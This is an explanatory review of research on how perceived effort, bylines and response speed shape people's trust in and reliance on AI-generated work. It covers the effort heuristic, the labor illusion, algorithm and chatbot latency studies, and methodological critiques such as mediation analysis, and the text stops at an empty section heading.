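# How perceived effort and authorship affect trust in AI work and human oversight of it

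## The main ideas and how they are tested

People judge a piece of work partly by how hard it seems to have been to make, whether someone meant it to be as it is, and who made it. Psychologists were studying these judgments well before chatbots, often with paintings and poems. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or music on request, has made them matter in practice. They can affect whether people use what an AI system produces, how closely they check it, and whether they accept its use in settings such as schools and government offices.

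A fluent essay or a convincing portrait used to be fair evidence that a skilled person had spent time on it, but a language model can now write the essay in seconds at almost no cost. In *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025) note that such systems imitate the finished form of human work without following the process that leads a person to it. Looking more closely does not help much either. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) describe a large test in which people did no better than chance at telling AI-generated faces from photographs, and training them to spot flaws helped very little. People are left to rely on what they are told about a work's origin, in a byline, a label or a disclosure.

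### Effort, intention and authorship

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) gave American readers a story of about 200 words. Some readers saw it credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", some to Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and some saw no author at all. Claude had written the whole story. Average ratings barely changed with the byline, but guesses about how long the story took to write did. A typical guess was 148 minutes for J. Taylor, 75 minutes with no author line and 6 minutes for Claude.

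A byline can change readers' beliefs about the effort, intention and authorship behind a work all at once. Effort is the time and labour that went into the work. Experiments almost always study perceived effort, which is people's guess at the actual effort. The habit of judging quality by that guess is called the effort heuristic. Intention is whether someone meant the work to do or express what it does. Authorship belongs to the person or system that others credit with the work and expect to answer for it.

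Effort, intention and authorship often occur together, but they do not have to. A president who reads out a ghostwritten speech is its author in the sense that matters to voters, and will have to defend every line, although a staff member did the work. A lucky snapshot has an author who made almost no effort and did not plan what makes the picture good. A forged Vermeer may take months of deliberate work, but it carries a false name.

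With an AI-written story, effort, intention and responsibility are all open to dispute. The system wrote the story in seconds, though its user may have spent an afternoon rewording the request. The intention may be the user's, or there may be none behind any particular sentence. The user, the publisher and the company that built the system can each refuse to take responsibility for the result.

### Trust, reliance and legitimacy

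Judgments about how a work was made matter in practice when they change what people are willing to do with it. Research on this distinguishes between terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another's actions. In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with machines such as autopilots and paper-mill controllers, Lee and See call this the most widely accepted definition, but they prefer to call trust an attitude. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes the intention to use it, and the intention may or may not lead to use. Reliance is this last step, the act of following an output or taking advice. Other things can intervene before it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system fully but have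 no time to switch it on. Researchers therefore measure trust with ratings and reliance with choices.

People can also use AI that they don't trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026), a graduate student called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because nothing else was available at two in the morning. Other students in the study trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. The study's eight interviews show that people's trust in a source can differ from their use of it, but not how common this is, and they record what students said about their habits rather than the habits themselves. Still, they suggest to tool designers that a change that raises trust scores may not affect use. Trust scores also don't show whether people follow the tool when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong (calibrated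 reliance), so *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls for researchers to measure that behaviour directly.

Some philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for AI at all. Annette Baier noted that Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk, might be disappointed if he slept in but could hardly feel betrayed. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) builds on this example to argue that we rely on an alarm clock or a climbing rope, whereas trusting or distrusting someone already means treating them as a person. Most experiments on AI use "trust" in a thinner sense, to mean a confident expectation that leaves a person exposed if it fails. A high trust rating for a chatbot is therefore not evidence that people think it could betray them.

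Legitimacy is the perception that an action or institution is proper and deserves acceptance. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) defines it as perceived appropriateness under a society's rules, values and norms. The paper also distinguishes organisations that people take for granted from those they have examined and found proper. People seldom take a new use of AI for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* calls legitimacy in this sense descriptive, because it concerns what people believe about an authority. Whether the authority is in fact justified is a normative question, which researchers cannot settle with a survey. People can also trust a system without considering its use legitimate. For example, a defendant might believe that an algorithm predicts reoffending better than a judge does and still think that courts should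 not use it.

### The attribution experiment

The story study is an attribution experiment, in which everyone sees the same item and only the stated maker differs. The researchers write two or more versions of the line that credits the item and randomly assign each reader one version. They then ask everyone the same questions, often answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and also ask who the author was, to identify readers who missed the label. Finally, they compare the groups' average answers.

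Holding the item fixed matters because human and AI work usually differ in more than the label. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, people who did not know who wrote the stories felt a little less empathy for those by ChatGPT than for those by humans, and the gap more than doubled when the researchers revealed who wrote each story. That larger gap combines a reaction to the writing with a reaction to the label. When the text is identical, differences in the writing can't affect the comparison, and random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in taste, mood and opinion of AI. Any difference too large to be chance must then come from the label.

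Some studies swap the labels. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) showed people the same texts with no label, the true label and a false label. People's selections shifted by 13.7 percentage points between the true and false labels.

The memory check is a weak point in Todasco and Cesare's study, which recruited 300 readers and excluded 43 who got the author wrong. In one of the six combinations of story and byline, 27% of readers failed the check, compared with 12% across the other five. The study assigned bylines at random, but excluding the readers who failed may have left groups that differed in ways the original groups did not.

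Even when run well, this design cannot show whether AI work is better or worse than human work if one maker produced every item. Testing that requires an experiment that varies the real maker and the stated maker separately, as Mitrevska and colleagues did with faces. In their laboratory sample of 30 people, brain responses varied with the label but did not clearly differ between generated and real faces. They also warn that most labelling studies depend on self-report, and a visible label makes it easy for participants to guess what the researchers are testing. Someone who feels they ought to disapprove of AI art may rate it lower without having enjoyed it any less.

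A harder problem is that the label may change more than one of the reader's beliefs. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied surveys that describe an imaginary country as "a democracy" or "not a democracy" and then ask about going to war with it. The description changes beliefs about where the country is as well as how it is governed, so a difference in answers might be a reaction to its location. Such surveys violate what the paper calls information equivalence, which requires that the versions change the belief under study and leave background beliefs alone. The paper found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based experiments it reviewed.

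The word "AI" on a story is open to the same objection. It lowers readers' estimates of how long the story took to write, and it may also make them less inclined to think that the plot is original or that a real summer lies behind it. The human byline in the story study also supplied a nationality and a profession. An attribution experiment therefore measures the combined effect of everything readers infer from the label or byline. That is useful to a platform deciding whether to label AI stories, since real readers will react to the same combination, but it doesn't tell a psychologist whether effort is responsible. Dafoe and colleagues found that asking people to consider a scenario in the abstract did not help, and that spelling out background details fixed beliefs only about those details and closely related ones.

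Finally, outside experiments, people often encounter work with no label saying whether AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) looks at Amazon reviews by readers who came to suspect on their own that a book was AI-generated. Experiments that tell participants who made the work don't test how people form that suspicion.

### Effect size

Studies use different scales, so comparing them takes a common unit. The usual one is d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. In the story study, readers who saw the human byline gave an average rating of 4.72 and readers who saw the AI byline gave 4.52. The standard deviations were 1.28 and 1.54, which pool to about 1.42. So

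d = (4.72 − 4.52) / 1.42 ≈ 0.14

By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. More intuitively, if ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen reader who saw the human byline would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 54% of the time. If the byline made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

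The study's estimate is too imprecise to show that the true effect is small. With roughly 80 readers per group, the 95% confidence interval for this d runs from about −0.17 to 0.45, which includes a slight preference for the AI byline, no effect, and a penalty close to medium size. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.14, the researchers would have needed around 800 readers per group, and Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that they could not reliably detect an effect this small. A much larger series of experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, summarised by Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, found that disclosing AI use lowered evaluations of writing by 6.2% on average. The gap in the story study is about 4%, so the two results are closer than the headlines "penalty" and "no penalty" would suggest.

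### Mediation analysis

If a label lowers ratings, one possible explanation is that people think the work took less effort. The standard way to support this explanation is mediation analysis. It divides the label's total effect into an indirect part, which runs through an intermediate variable (the mediator), and a direct part, which does not. In the story study, the mediator is the reader's guess about writing time.

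The calculation needs two estimates. One, a, is how far the label shifts the guess. The other, b, is how much enjoyment rises with the guess among readers who saw the same label. Multiplying them gives the indirect effect, ab, and the direct effect, c′, is whatever remains:

total effect = ab + c′

For one of the two stories, the AI byline cut the guessed writing time to about a twelfth of that with the human byline, a drop of 2.48 units on the researchers' logarithmic scale. Each extra unit went with 0.40 more points of enjoyment on a seven-point scale, so the indirect effect of the AI byline through guessed time was a loss of about one point (2.48 × 0.40). The direct effect was about 1.1 points in favour of the AI byline, so the total effect was close to zero.

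Taken literally, the result means that readers rated the story lower because the machine wrote it quickly, then raised their ratings by almost exactly the same amount for some unknown reason. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that b, the estimated effect of perceived writing time on enjoyment, is too large. Readers were randomly assigned a label, but they made their own guesses about writing time. A reader who enjoyed the story may conclude that it must have taken a while, in which case enjoyment affects the guess. A generous reader may also give high numbers to both questions. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, adds that an unmeasured mediator can cause the same problem. If the AI byline also weakens readers' sense that someone meant something by the story, and this lowers their enjoyment, the analysis will still attribute the loss to writing time because the two beliefs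 are correlated.

Random assignment protects the estimate of the total effect from such an error. Since the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, any exaggeration of the indirect effect must produce an equal error of opposite sign in the direct effect. This mistake would produce two large estimates that cancel, but so would two real, opposing effects. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using statistics from the same experiment. Todasco and Cesare label their mediation analysis exploratory.

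One response is to ask how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to account for the link between mediator and outcome. *Three Sensitivity-Analysis Methods to Assess Unmeasured Pretreatment Confounding Bias* compares ways of doing this and finds, in simulations, that stronger links are generally harder to explain away. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* is more critical of the whole approach and recommends studying mechanisms through the design of the experiment. For effort, the obvious design keeps the maker the same and tells some readers that the work took an hour and others a month. A difference in ratings between the groups shows that a claim about time can change ratings. The caution about information equivalence still applies, because a month of work may also suggest a more serious writer.

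## Effort as a sign of quality

Most later research on the effort heuristic starts from *The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt, 2004). The study used the design just described, varying the stated hours of work for a poem, a pair of paintings and a piece of medieval armour.

### A poem, two paintings and a piece of armour

Everyone in the poem experiment read the same poem and was told that the study was about how people evaluate poetry. Some readers were told that the poet had spent 4 hours on it, others 18 hours. Everyone rated how much they enjoyed the poem and how good it was, and estimated what a poetry magazine would pay for it. The 18-hour group gave it a higher combined score for enjoyment and quality, and thought a magazine would pay more for it.

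For the paintings experiment, the researchers used two works by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. They told half of the participants that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and told the other half the opposite. Each person rated the paintings one at a time and then compared them directly. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought that one had. Their estimates of what the paintings were worth shifted in the same way. Because the researchers swapped the hours, a difference in quality between the paintings could not explain why preferences followed the hours.

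Some participants in this experiment described themselves as art experts. They relied on the hours no less than the novices did, even though practice might be expected to reduce that reliance. Because these participants called themselves experts, the finding covers people who feel confident about art, who may or may not be good at judging it.

In the armour experiment, people rated pictures of medieval arms and armour on a computer screen. For the last piece, the researchers told half of them that the blacksmith had needed 110 hours and the other half that he had needed 15. They also showed some people a sharp image of the piece and others a low-resolution one. People rated the piece higher when they were told the longer time, and the gap was wider for the low-resolution image, which gave them little else to judge by.

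The armour result is relevant to AI because people often ask AI systems for things they would struggle to judge. For example, a reader who needs a summary of a legal case usually can't easily check it against the case itself.

These experiments do not show that people judge badly by paying attention to hours. Readers were given one of two times for the same poem, and at most one of those times can have been true, so at least half the readers had false information. Outside the laboratory, what people learn about how long a work took is usually true. If works that took longer are better on average, considering the hours will make people's judgments more accurate.

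### Repeating the experiments

Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the poem and paintings experiments. On MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, they replicated the paintings result but not the poem result. A revised poem experiment on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, gave mixed results. They did not repeat the armour experiment, so the finding that people rely on effort more when quality is hard to see depends on the original study. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online index of repeated studies, lists no other replication of *The effort heuristic*, though the index may be incomplete.

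The paintings result may have held up better because each participant was told how long two paintings took. Few people know whether 18 hours is a long time to spend on a poem, but someone who hears that one painting took 4 hours and another 26 can compare the two without knowing what is normal. But the comparison also makes it easier to guess what the researchers are testing, and some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. If the comparison does matter, beliefs about effort should influence people most when they see works side by side, for example when a client compares a hand-painted illustration with one that a machine made in seconds.

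### Effort or talent

People also see ease as a sign of good work. Emanuele Arielli, writing about AI art, describes two traditional views of effort. In one, a skilled artist's work is admirable because it looks easy, and the ease is a sign of genius or inspiration. The other, from the Romantic era, emphasizes the artist's inner struggle. A painting finished in an afternoon might suggest brilliance on the first view and a lack of inner struggle on the second.

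Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, tested how the belief that good art takes effort, or that it takes talent, affects what people infer from effort. In one experiment, they presented participants with one of these two theories. In another, they changed only the order of the questions, so that some people judged the quality of the work first and others judged the artist's talent first. In both experiments, people inferred high quality from high effort only when they had in mind the idea that good art takes effort.

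Cho and Schwarz conclude that people can form such rules on the spot, from whichever everyday theory the question brings to mind. The effort heuristic is therefore less of a fixed bias than its name suggests. This may also help explain why results differ between studies, since an experimenter who asks "how good is this?" before asking about the maker's ability may find a larger effect of effort than one who asks in the reverse order. People who think an AI system is highly capable could take its speed as a further sign of ability, while people who see it as a way of cutting corners could take the same speed as a sign of carelessness.

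### The labor illusion

Kruger and colleagues told people about effort, while Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, showed people a website that appeared to be putting in effort. They built an imitation of a popular travel-booking site and asked 266 people to search it for the same trip. Some got their results at once. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds in front of a progress bar, and some of them also saw a changing list of the sites that the service was searching and the fares it was "finding". The search was simulated, and everyone received the same flights at the same prices.

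The participants then answered four questions about the value of the service, including whether it was high quality and how much they would pay for it. On a seven-point scale, people who had watched the search gave an average rating of 5.36, compared with 4.96 for people who had watched only the progress bar, which is close to a medium effect (d ≈ 0.47). Waiting itself did not raise ratings, which tended to fall as the wait grew longer, with or without the display.

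Buell and Norton next asked 118 people to use two sites, one that gave results instantly and one that made them wait, and to choose between them. When the slower site displayed its search, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60. Choosing a site is closer to real behaviour than rating one, but the participants were not actually buying flights.

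A display of work seems to do more than inform people that a site is doing a lot. Buell and Norton showed some participants a message that the site was preparing to search 100 websites, along with a list of them, and then made them wait 30 seconds with only a progress bar. These participants believed that the site had searched 53 websites on average, against 28 among people who had watched the display. Yet they rated the site's value at 4.49, compared with 5.13 among people who had watched.

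Another experiment varied the amount of work directly. The site reported searching either 3 websites and returned 15 results, or reported searching 36 and returned 433, but the best flight was the same. Across both versions, showing the search raised the average rating from 4.46 to 4.89, and Buell and Norton found no reliable effect of the number of websites. They conclude that the display matters and that the quantity of work does not appear to play a significant role. The evidence about quantity is weaker. The display raised ratings by a statistically significant 0.69 points with 36 websites, but by 0.21 with 3, a gap that chance could easily produce. The 3-website groups had only 54 people and the 36-website groups 62, too few to rule out that a display works better when there is more work to show.

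Buell and Norton think the cause is a kind of gratitude. People see a service working hard on their behalf, feel they should give something back and value it more. Their mediation analysis fits this account but shares the weaknesses of that method. Their measure of perceived effort also overlaps with their measure of value. Two of the three questions about effort asked how much expertise the website had and how thorough it had been, and someone who thinks a service is good will probably rate it highly on both. The effort and value scores would therefore tend to rise together even if effort made no difference.

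Showing effort can also backfire. In their last experiment, Buell and Norton built a dating site and sent each of 280 people a match with a compatibility score of 96.4%. The matches differed only in their photographs. When the photograph was attractive, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated it 4.06, compared with 3.34 among people who got their match instantly, though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. When the photograph was unattractive, the rating was 3.24 among people who got their match instantly, 2.47 among those who had watched for 15 seconds, and 2.10 among those who had watched for 30 seconds. A service that shows its work and still gives a poor result may look incompetent, as the idea of talent would suggest.

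However, a wrong answer to a medical or legal question is often harder to recognise than an unattractive photograph. If users mistake a bad answer for a good one, the dating experiment gives no reason to expect that a display of work would make them rate it lower, and the labor illusion could raise their confidence in the error. Many users of AI already see something like Buell and Norton's display, since chatbots usually show their answers as they write them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Worth the Wait?* that the same text wins fewer blind votes when it appears all at once.

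Showing people the work can change how it is done. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay let diners and cooks see each other. Customers reported 17.3% higher quality, and the time it took to get orders through the kitchen fell by 13.2%. In the version published in 2017, these figures are 22.2% and 19.2%. Diners who gave the kitchen credit were responding to a service that had become faster, whereas the animated list on the travel site did not improve the flights.

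### The argument, and where it fails for AI

The habit of judging work by effort amounts to a short argument:

1. More effort usually gives better work.
2. This work took little effort.
3. So this work is probably worse.

*Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and the creative economy, says that AI "has severed the link between quality and effort", because a photorealistic image that once took 100 hours now takes 10 seconds. If that is right, the argument that effort indicates quality fails at its first step, but the evidence is more mixed.

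Even for human work, the claim that more effort usually gives better results is safest when it is about one person spending longer on one task. Comparing different people mixes effort with skill, because a practised illustrator may do in an hour what a beginner could not do in ten. People's impressions of their own work are also a poor guide. *Work More, Then Feel More* describes an experiment in which 35 people each wrote an advertising slogan, and one group had to put in more effort than the other. The high-effort group rated their own slogans at 4.84 on average, compared with 3.95 for the low-effort group. When 24 independent judges scored the same slogans, the averages were 2.54 and 2.48, a difference well within chance. Slogans may depend on inspiration more than most work does, so the result may not apply to other tasks. But it shows how people could come to believe that effort improved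 their work when others see no difference in quality.

Effort justification is the tendency to overvalue the results of one's own labour. In a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills, students went through a mild or an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group, and those who had the embarrassing one rated the group more highly. The effort heuristic concerns other people's effort, but both tendencies could affect how the same piece of AI work is judged. Someone who spent an afternoon rewording a request may overrate the result, while a reader who assumes it took ten seconds may underrate it.

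An AI system's slower answers are sometimes better, but not always. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning models, which compute for longer before they answer, are also stronger. However, a service can store an answer and replay it in a fraction of a second without any loss of quality. Comparing a machine's seconds with a person's hours is even less useful, because people have learned roughly how much care an hour of human attention allows, but have no such experience with a second of computation.

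Claims that a work took little effort are often guesses, and the travel site shows how easily a display can mislead people. With AI, people may also judge the model's effort and overlook the user's. In Todasco and Cesare's study, the typical reader thought Claude had taken 6 minutes to write its story. An estimate like that covers the drafting but leaves out any work the user did before or after it, such as choosing between versions, checking facts or rewriting the ending. A reader who correctly guesses that the draft was quick can therefore still misjudge how much work went into the finished piece.

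Some evidence suggests that people revise their view of AI work when they learn more about how it was made. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 university students about signs of effort in creative work. Videos of the process and records of the time spent most influenced the students' judgments of authenticity and value, while visible imperfections had little influence. Signs of effort improved their view of AI-generated work too, although 72.9% said they would pay more for work made by a person. The sample was small, and the students' answers may not match what they would buy.

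Even if effort usually goes with quality in people's work, it doesn't follow that an AI system's work is probably worse because it took little effort. People's quick work is often poor because they were hurried, bored or unwilling to redo a weak passage. An AI system's speed has none of these causes. The system may still be wrong in other ways, such as by inventing a source, but it can do that as easily in a slow answer as in a fast one.

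### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives a sense of how large the mistake can be. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all works of some kind are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones took high effort. The table shows how many of 100 such works would fall into each group.

| | Good works | Bad works | Chance that a work in this row is good |
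|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 40 | 20 | 40 / 60 ≈ 67% |
| Low effort | 10 | 30 | 10 / 40 = 25% |

Written as a formula, the chance that a low-effort work is good is

P(good | low effort) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%

In this example, a reader who knows nothing about the effort behind a work should put the chance that it is good at 50%. Learning that it took high effort should raise this to 67%, and learning that it took low effort should lower it to 25%, so the reader is right to mark down low-effort work.

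Now add an AI system that produces good and bad works equally fast, and suppose that half of its works are good. Every work it makes is a low-effort work, so the probability of low effort is 100% for the good ones and 100% for the bad ones:

P(good | low effort, AI) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 50%

Speed carries no information about quality here, so the reader's estimate should stay at 50%. A reader who applies the old rule will estimate 25%, which is 25 points too low.

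The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the work is good divided by its probability if the work is bad. Among the human works, the probability of low effort is 20% for good work and 60% for bad work. The ratio is therefore one third, so learning that a work took little effort cuts the odds that it is good to a third of what they were. For the AI works the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change.

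The error from judging quality by effort depends on how often the system's work is good. Suppose a reader using this rule estimates that 25% of a system's works are good. If the true share is 80%, the estimate is 55 points too low. If it is 25%, the estimate happens to be right, and if it is 10%, the estimate is 15 points too high. A person who distrusts fast AI answers may therefore be right about a weak system without having learned anything about it. They will give the same estimate after the system improves, or when they move to a task it does well. A better estimate would start from how often the system gets that kind of task right.

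The same arithmetic suggests why effort might matter more for a blurred picture than for a sharp one. Suppose a reader examines a human-made work and puts the odds that it is good at 9 to 1, a chance of 90%. Learning that it took little effort cuts the odds to a third of that, 3 to 1, or 75%. If the examination had put the odds at 99 to 1, low effort would reduce the chance only from 99% to about 97%. For a reader who cannot examine the work at all, the chance falls from 50% to 25%. A mistaken rule about effort therefore does little harm to an expert who can check an AI system's output directly, and much more to someone who can't check it and most needs the help.

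### Effort as a costly signal

The heuristic can be defended even if hours do not themselves produce quality, because people are less willing to spend hours on work they do not care about. Economists call this kind of sign a costly signal. It is informative because people who lack the quality in question find it too hard to send. A reviewer who writes four pages of specific comments on a manuscript has almost certainly read it. A surveyor who spent two days in a house had time to look under the floorboards, and probably would not have stayed that long without intending to look.

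Fluent prose used to be a costly signal in this sense, but AI can now produce it with little effort. Other kinds of effort can still signal quality, and the most important is checking. Suppose that half of an AI system's drafts are good, and that a careful person who checks them can repair 30 of every 50 bad ones. Then 80% of the checked drafts are good, so knowing that someone spent an hour checking a draft raises the chance that it is good by 30 points. Knowing how long the system took to write the draft doesn't change that chance. Effort is most useful as a sign of quality when the reader cannot see quality directly, which is also when people seem to rely on effort most.

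Effort can also be evidence about a person. Psychologists have found, in research repeated in South Korea and France, that people credit those who work hard with better moral character, even when the extra effort produces nothing more. This can affect whom they choose to cooperate with. Judging by effort makes more sense when choosing a builder or business partner than when valuing a piece of work, because a person who takes care without immediate reward may also do so later, when nobody is watching. A colleague who passes on an AI summary without reading it has given evidence of how carefully they work, even if the summary turns out to be accurate.

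People sometimes value effort for itself, rather than as a sign of quality. A hand-knitted scarf can be a better present than a shop-bought one even if it is no warmer. Someone who pays extra for a poem because a person worked hard on it is mistaken only if that work did not happen, or if the buyer wrongly believes it made the poem better.

The defence of effort as a guide to quality works only for signals that are hard to fake. Suppose that people check half of the AI drafts in the example and pass on the rest unread, and that 80% of the checked drafts and 50% of the unread ones are good. If every draft arrives with a line saying that someone has reviewed it carefully, a reader who believes the line will put the chance of a good draft at 80%, when it is really 65%. People can add the line without checking the draft, so readers can't use it to distinguish checked drafts from unread ones.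 Buell and Norton's travel site suggests that people may give credit for such signals anyway. Its list of searches was an animation that made no difference to the flights it found, but most people who saw it still preferred that site to one that gave them the results at once.

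## How people read speed and effort in a machine

People usually can't see what a computer is doing, but they can see how long it takes. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. Participants thought an algorithm's prediction was less accurate when it had taken a long time. They thought the opposite of predictions made by people, which matches how people judge the work of poets and painters.

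### Slow colleagues and slow algorithms

Most of the studies used imaginary office work. For example, participants pretended to be sales officers and consulted either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast before predicting how many boxes of a product would sell. The colleague's or algorithm's prediction came with a note on its speed, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause". In the largest study, with 486 people, participants rated the accuracy of a colleague's slow predictions 4.85 out of 7 on average and the fast ones 3.34. They rated StatCast's slow predictions 4.69 and its fast ones 4.91.

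Slowness raised the colleague's rating by 1.5 points and lowered the algorithm's by 0.2. Participants rated the slow colleague, the slow algorithm and the fast algorithm about equally, and the fast colleague lower. This study's accuracy question began by reminding people of the response time, which may have prompted them to use it, but Efendić and colleagues found the same pattern in studies without the reminder.

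People seem to expect an algorithm to be fast. In another study, participants said how likely they were to ignore StatCast and ask a colleague instead. The average was 3.48 out of 7 after a fast prediction and 3.90 after a slow one. A separate group of 50 people, who learned nothing about speed, averaged 3.54, so participants apparently judged a slow algorithm more harshly but didn't favor a fast one. The penalty grew as people saw more predictions. When 236 people rated 12 football predictions that were either all fast or all slow, the gap between the groups was 0.44 points on the first and 0.78 on the last.

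In the final study, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 matches in the second tier of English football, each with a response time of either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13. They chose three predictions to bet on and earned five pence for each one that came true. The researchers had assigned the response times at random, so the times were unrelated to accuracy, yet 63.5% of the choices were fast predictions. The share was 67.6% among Americans and 59.3% among British participants, who knew the league better. This resembles the armour experiment, in which people relied more on the hours of work when they had little else to judge by.

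### Why a machine's effort earns little credit

Efendić and colleagues think the difference comes from how hard people believe a task is. In the study with 486 people, 81% said predicting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. Participants thought slow predictions had taken more effort, whether a colleague or StatCast made them. Those who saw more effort also tended to expect more accuracy from a colleague, but perceived effort and expected accuracy were unrelated for StatCast.

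This would explain why people rate an algorithm's slow predictions no higher than its fast ones, but not why they rate them lower. If people ignored a machine's effort, they would rate both the same. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign that the software has a bug, but they did not test this. Their evidence about effort comes from a mediation analysis and has the usual weaknesses of that method.

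A second explanation comes from research on how people judge each other's decisions. Kupor, Tormala and colleagues argue in *Thought Calibration* (2014) that observers want the amount of thought to match the difficulty of the choice. In one of their experiments, 347 people believed they were connected online to a man called Mark, who was choosing between two microwaves. Their screens moved on after 15 or 90 seconds, which they took to be Mark's decision time. When the microwaves differed in many features, people were more open to Mark's advice if he had taken 90 seconds (4.27 out of 7, against 3.57 for 15 seconds). When the microwaves differed only in colour, people were more open to it if he had taken 15 seconds (4.38, against 3.91).

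Kupor and colleagues found a similar pattern with blackjack, a card game in which a player tries to get close to 21 without going over. Participants liked a player who thought hard about taking another card when he held 15 and the next card could lose him the game. They did not favor him for thinking hard when he held 5 and another card could do no harm. Across the experiments, the preference for careful thought about hard choices was stronger than the preference for quick decisions about easy ones.

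On this view, a slow algorithm seems to be struggling with a decision that should be easy. Efendić and colleagues tested the idea in two studies of 100 people each by telling participants how much information the forecaster had. Predictions about a student or employee were very difficult with one or two useful facts and easy with nine or ten. When the task was difficult, people rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones. When it was easy, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one study, and speed made no reliable difference in the other.

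But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because slowness still helped colleagues more than it helped algorithms in both studies. In another study, the penalty for slow algorithms disappeared when the researchers described the forecaster as having average expertise. People then rated slow predictions as more accurate from both algorithms and humans.

### Time to think

A delay also gives the user time to think. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) asked people to make simple visual judgments with an algorithm's advice, and varied the algorithm's accuracy and speed. When the algorithm was slower, people followed a good one more and a bad one somewhat less, which is a step towards calibrated reliance. Park's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*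 (2020), reports that many participants said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare the algorithm's way of estimating with their own.

A pause can improve people's judgment even though they generally prefer fast algorithms. Efendić and colleagues asked whether speed changed how accurate a prediction seemed, whereas Park and colleagues asked whether it changed how well people separated good advice from bad. The tasks also differed. Park's participants looked at a picture and could compare their own estimate with the algorithm's, but Efendić's participants imagined working in a sales office and had almost nothing to check StatCast's number against. A pause is more likely to improve judgment when the user can do something useful during it.

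### Waiting for a chatbot

StatCast produced numbers, and most people think calculation is easy for a computer. They may think writing an essay or advising a friend on a career change is harder for one. If people value effort more when a task seems hard, a pause that would reduce trust in a forecasting program could increase trust in a chatbot.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested this with 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants. Each person completed three tasks with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others had advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend. Depending on the group, the first word of each answer appeared 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the request, and the rest followed at the same pace for everyone. During the wait the screen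 showed only a pulsing cursor, so participants had to decide for themselves what the pause meant.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The difference between 2 and 9 seconds is a small effect (d ≈ 0.31). People also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but the difference in usefulness between 2 and 20 seconds was not reliable. The delay made no detectable difference to how much they trusted the information, how many requests they sent or how often they copied the text.

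Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. This weakens the comparison because the rule allowed an extra 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so it may have removed different kinds of people from each.

Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after long waits. One person who had waited 20 seconds said the answers were fine but the delay "made me question if my internet cut off". This is close to the suspicion of a bug that Efendić and colleagues proposed.

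Delays do not help every kind of chatbot. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) tested agents that hold open-ended conversations and reports that slower replies made them seem less competent and made people less willing to talk to them again. Perhaps a pause that seems like thought when someone is drafting a document seems like inattention in a conversation.

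### Displays of thinking

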